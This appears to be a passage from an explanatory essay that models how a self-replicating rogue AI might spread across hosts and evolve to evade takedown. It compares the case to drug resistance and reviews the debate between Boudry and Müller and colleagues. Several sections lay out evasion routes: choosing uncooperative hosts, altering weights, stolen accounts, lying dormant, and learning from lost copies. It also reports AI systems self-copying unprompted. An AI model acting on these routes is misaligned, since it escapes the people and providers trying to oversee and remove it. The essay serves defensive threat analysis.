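Coverage does not have to be perfect if the remaining hosts remove at least some copies. At 90% coverage, the population would shrink if the other hosts removed more than about 1.2% of copies a day. A host that takes two months on average to act on a complaint removes about 1.7% a day, so in this model a very slow host is much better than one that refuses to act.

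If the AI can choose uncooperative hosts, coverage limits how many copies there can be but does not slow their spread until those hosts are full. Suppose 10,000 places in the world could each run one copy. At 90% coverage, 1,000 of them are safe for the AI, and a single copy could multiply to fill them in about 69 days. At 99% coverage, only 100 are safe, and filling them would take 46 days.

New copies would have to go to cooperating hosts once the safe places were full. If 1,000 copies in safe places kept copying at the same rate, those hosts would have to remove about 125 copies a day indefinitely and have about 250 on their machines at any time.

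### The argument that selection favours evasive copies

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that incomplete control would also change the AI. In their paper *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. A rogue AI copying itself between hosts would be in an ecosystem scenario.

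*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that any imperfect control would select most strongly for traits that enable escape. It compares this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics and pests to pesticides. The comparison holds only if copies of an AI meet the conditions for selection.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) lists three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, they must pass on their differences, and the differences must affect how well they survive or reproduce. He argues that AI agents meet all three, because developers build them from different algorithms and data, adapt them from earlier versions, and replace those that are less accurate or more expensive. But he is describing many AI systems competing in a market, and copies of a single rogue AI may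 differ much less.

Unequal survival can change a population even without reproduction, as the simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* illustrate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 copies of a rogue AI can evade a takedown that removes 95% of the rest. About 60 copies remain, and the evasive share rises from 1% to 17%. But there are still only 10 evasive copies, and they become a larger threat only if they can multiply.

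### Weights, instructions, memory and software

Copies of an AI could differ in their weights, in the written instructions that guide them, in their stored memories, or in the software they use.

| Part | How copies could come to differ | Does a new copy inherit the difference? | When would it affect removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, or merging with another model | Yes, if the parent sends the altered file | If hosts search for the exact file |
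| Instructions | The AI rewrites them | Yes, if the parent sends its current version | If hosts look for behaviour that the instructions control |
| Memory | Each copy has different experiences | Only if the parent sends its records | If the records show where earlier copies disappeared |
| Software | The AI writes or downloads new tools | Yes, if the parent sends the tools as well | If hosts search for particular programs or traffic |

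Weights are the least likely to vary by chance. HIV often miscopies its genes, but computers routinely check files for errors and resend damaged parts. Changes to the weights would therefore come mostly from training, which usually takes more hardware than running the model. Training an adapter, a small file that modifies a model without replacing all its weights, reduces the hardware needed.

The other parts are easy to change. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested AI agents that improve themselves by updating their model, memory, tools or workflow, and found new risks from all four kinds of change. For example, some agents became less alert to risks as they accumulated memories, and some adopted code that looked useful but leaked data. These tests show that agents can change in harmful ways without anyone intending it, but not that the changes would help a copy avoid removal.

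In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) treat prompts, memories, adapters, tools and code as things that an AI agent can pass on. They point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. They propose testing whether an AI system has everything it needs to evolve: a way to create new copies, inheritance, variation, selection pressure, and access to outside resources such as cloud computing. They would also require developers to record each version's ancestry, which could help investigators identify which copies share a weakness.

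Which differences between copies affect survival depends largely on how hosts remove the AI. If a host deletes only files that exactly match a known model, changing a single weight could let a copy escape. Cutting power to a whole data centre stops every copy there, whatever its weights or instructions, so only a copy's location affects its survival. If all copies share one memory and one set of instructions, selection has little variation to act on.

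### How quickly could evasive copies take over?

The coverage model can give a rough idea. Suppose one copy in 1,000 differs in a way that makes cooperating hosts take ten times as long to find it, so they remove it at a rate of 0.05 a day instead of 0.50. Suppose also that its descendants inherit the difference and that all new copies land at random.

| Coverage | Ordinary copies double every | Evasive copies double every | Time until half of all copies are evasive |
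|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | 7 days | Never |
| 50% | 13 days | 9 days | 266 days |
| 90% | 57 days | 12 days | 149 days |
| 99% | 556 days | 14 days | 139 days |

Higher coverage gives evasive copies a larger advantage, because it removes more of their competitors. It also slows the production of new copies, so fewer new variants arise. The same trade-off produces the inverted U for drugs. But in this model, the risk does not fall to zero as coverage approaches 100%, because copies at the remaining hosts keep multiplying.

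The table assumes that an evasive variant already exists. New variants of an AI would appear much more slowly than new variants of HIV do in a patient. A thousand copies of an AI would make only about 100 new copies a day, most of them probably unchanged. The wait for an evasive variant could therefore be longer than the time that variant then takes to spread.

Selection would be even stronger for copies that avoid cooperating hosts. A variant that sent new copies only to uncooperative hosts would double every seven days. At 90% coverage, it would grow from one copy in 1,000 to half of all copies in about 79 days, compared with 149 days for the variant that is harder to find. Once most copies avoided cooperating hosts, the ability to evade those hosts' checks would give little further advantage until the uncooperative hosts were full. At these rates, copies that are hard to reach would become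 common before copies that are hard to detect.

### Adapting without selection

An AI might become harder to remove without selection. It could notice that copies with a certain kind of account keep disappearing, try another kind, and tell the other copies what worked. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another shared findings in July 2026, though it objects to calling them rogue.

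In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model of three ways a population can adapt when its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherited, and the population changes only because some lineages grow faster than others. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also pass on what they learn. In "agent-directed" evolution, individuals create several variants of their own behaviour, test them and keep the best.

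Individuals in the model choose between two actions, only one of which works in any generation. For a rogue AI, these might be renting cloud servers and hacking other people's machines. If renting works in a share p of generations and a share f of copies choose it, the growth they lose by choosing badly is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

The loss is zero when f equals p. Suppose renting used to work 90% of the time, and 90% of copies rent. A crackdown then reduces p to 0.1. If the copies do not change their behaviour, the loss is 1.76, and their growth factor in a typical generation is only about 17% of the best possible. If enough copies switch to hacking that half of them now hack, the loss falls to 0.37 and the growth factor rises to about 69% of the best possible.

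Selection can take arbitrarily long to produce this switch if copies that already behave the right way are very rare. Learning avoids that delay. Lo and Zhao found that agent-directed evolution adapts fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest, if individuals learn well enough. Trying more variants speeds up adaptation, but with diminishing returns. At best, the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so trying 1,000 instead of 10 only triples it. These results are mathematical, and the model does not include defenders who respond to what the AI does.

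A rogue AI would also have to work out why its copies were disappearing. A deleted copy cannot report what happened, so the others might learn only that it had stopped replying. They could easily blame the wrong thing, such as the payment card when the provider had recognised the network traffic. Lo and Zhao show that when individuals judge their variants by the wrong standard, trying more variants only makes them settle on the wrong behaviour faster. Defenders might therefore gain time by not telling a suspended customer how they identified the account.

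Communication also has drawbacks for the AI. Messages between copies can lead investigators from one to another. If every copy adopts the same new plan, a single countermeasure may work against all of them. Copies that did not communicate would adapt more slowly, but they would be harder to trace and would probably not all fail at once.

Unlike bacteria, an AI could also prepare for a countermeasure before meeting it, by reading about how providers detect misuse. Incomplete action would not have caused that resistance, although it could still show the AI which preparations worked.

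### Missed doses, dropped drugs and refuges

Intermittent enforcement resembles missed doses, but it may be less dangerous than having some hosts that never remove copies. Suppose every host in the model removes copies half of the time, in short alternating periods. The average removal rate is 0.25 a day, well above the copying rate of 0.10, so the number of copies halves about every five days. If half of the hosts act all the time and the other half never do, the number doubles every 13 days, because copies can persist and multiply on the hosts that never act.

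Long pauses are riskier. If every host stopped enforcement for 30 days, the number of copies would grow 20-fold, and reversing that growth would take more than a week of full enforcement. The AI could also lie dormant as a stored file until enforcement ended.

Weakened enforcement could create something like the mutant selection window. If an understaffed provider investigated only its largest customers, copies that spent little would survive while the others disappeared. This would favour low spending, whether the copies inherited the habit or learned it. A provider that stopped looking for copies altogether would not have this effect, because all copies would then do equally well.

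Dropping one of several safeguards is much like dropping a drug from a combination. Suppose a provider checks its customers' identities, payments and network traffic. Suppose also that one in 100 copies of a rogue AI can get past each check. If these abilities are independent, one copy in a million can get past all three, so the expected number among 50,000 copies is 0.05. If the provider drops the traffic check, one in 10,000 can get past the other two, and the expected number rises to five.

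But the abilities may not be independent. An account stolen from a verified, paying customer could pass both the identity check and the payment check, much as one pump can expel two drugs from a bacterium. An AI could also learn to defeat the checks one at a time if some hosts used only identity checks and others only traffic checks. American rootworms had a similar opportunity when farmers grew single-toxin and two-toxin corn in the same years. So using several safeguards at every host could be safer than using different ones at different hosts, even if the average number per host is the same.

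The refuge for Bt crops has no evident counterpart in action against rogue AI. It depends on susceptible insects mating with resistant ones. An AI copies itself without mating, so leaving ordinary copies running would not make the evasive ones easier to remove. Two models can be merged, but nothing would force an evasive copy to merge with an ordinary one.

Ordinary copies could still compete with evasive ones for computers. If hiding took time and computing power, evasive copies would multiply more slowly than ordinary ones where nobody was looking for them, just as resistance can be a handicap to an insect in a refuge. But an AI could avoid this handicap by not hiding when it was safe, whereas an insect cannot switch off its resistance genes. Uncooperative hosts therefore let the AI survive without acting as a useful refuge.

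### Could a hunted AI keep going?

Some people doubt that a rogue AI could sustain itself long enough to evolve. In the earlier example of a model with a trillion weights, each copy cost about $29,000 a month to run. If the AI started with one copy and the number doubled every week, there would be about 1,000 after ten weeks, costing about $30 million a month in total. The AI would have to earn or steal that money without attracting attention. Hacked machines would cost it nothing, but few have suitable chips, and their owners might notice if those chips were constantly busy.

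Sceptics in a discussion on the philosopher Maarten Boudry's website doubted that an AI using so much computing could hide. They also pointed out that computer viruses and worms have spread since the 1980s without taking over the internet, and argued that a rogue AI would face the same constant pressure from the security industry.

Boudry takes a more moderate position in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which also appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He thinks some AI systems will probably "go feral" (reproduce without human supervision) eventually, either by accident or because someone releases them. He accepts that trying to eradicate them would select for evasion and that removing every copy would probably be very hard. But he expects an arms race in which neither side wins permanently, with well-behaved AI systems helping to hunt the feral ones.

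He is more sceptical about how close this is. AI developers currently choose which systems to develop further and favour helpful, obedient ones, which he compares to domesticating animals. He argues that a desire for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. With one new copy every ten days, a thousand generations would take about 27 years. However, a copy could evade a particular check without a desire for dominance, and a single change might be enough. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without supervision.

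Human supporters could change a rogue AI's finances and how fast it adapts. Müller and colleagues note that criminals may choose AI systems for their offensive abilities. Boudry replies that this is breeding by people with bad intentions, not natural selection. The distinction matters for predicting how an AI's aims will change, but defenders would face an evasive AI either way. A criminal could also supply the AI with money and accounts.

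Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that the threat may be closer than he thinks. They cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which models broke into computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that evolution could begin once AI systems have them. They also invoke the precautionary principle, that a lack of certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm, which supports acting early but does not show that a rogue AI could survive.

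The tests show that some AI systems can copy themselves under conditions set up by researchers. Surviving for months would also require money or stolen computing power, and the ability to recover from repeated removals. Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote in May 2026 that it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents used inside AI companies, on machines the company controls, not AI spreading between hosts.

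Computer worms are an imperfect guide to which side is right. Conficker survived for years on neglected computers, which suggests that complete removal is difficult even when a program cannot think. Unlike a worm, which can run on almost any computer, a highly capable AI needs expensive chips that relatively few companies own. However, it might be able to redesign itself, whereas Conficker depended on its author for that. A smaller AI could hide on many more machines but would probably be worse at planning around countermeasures.
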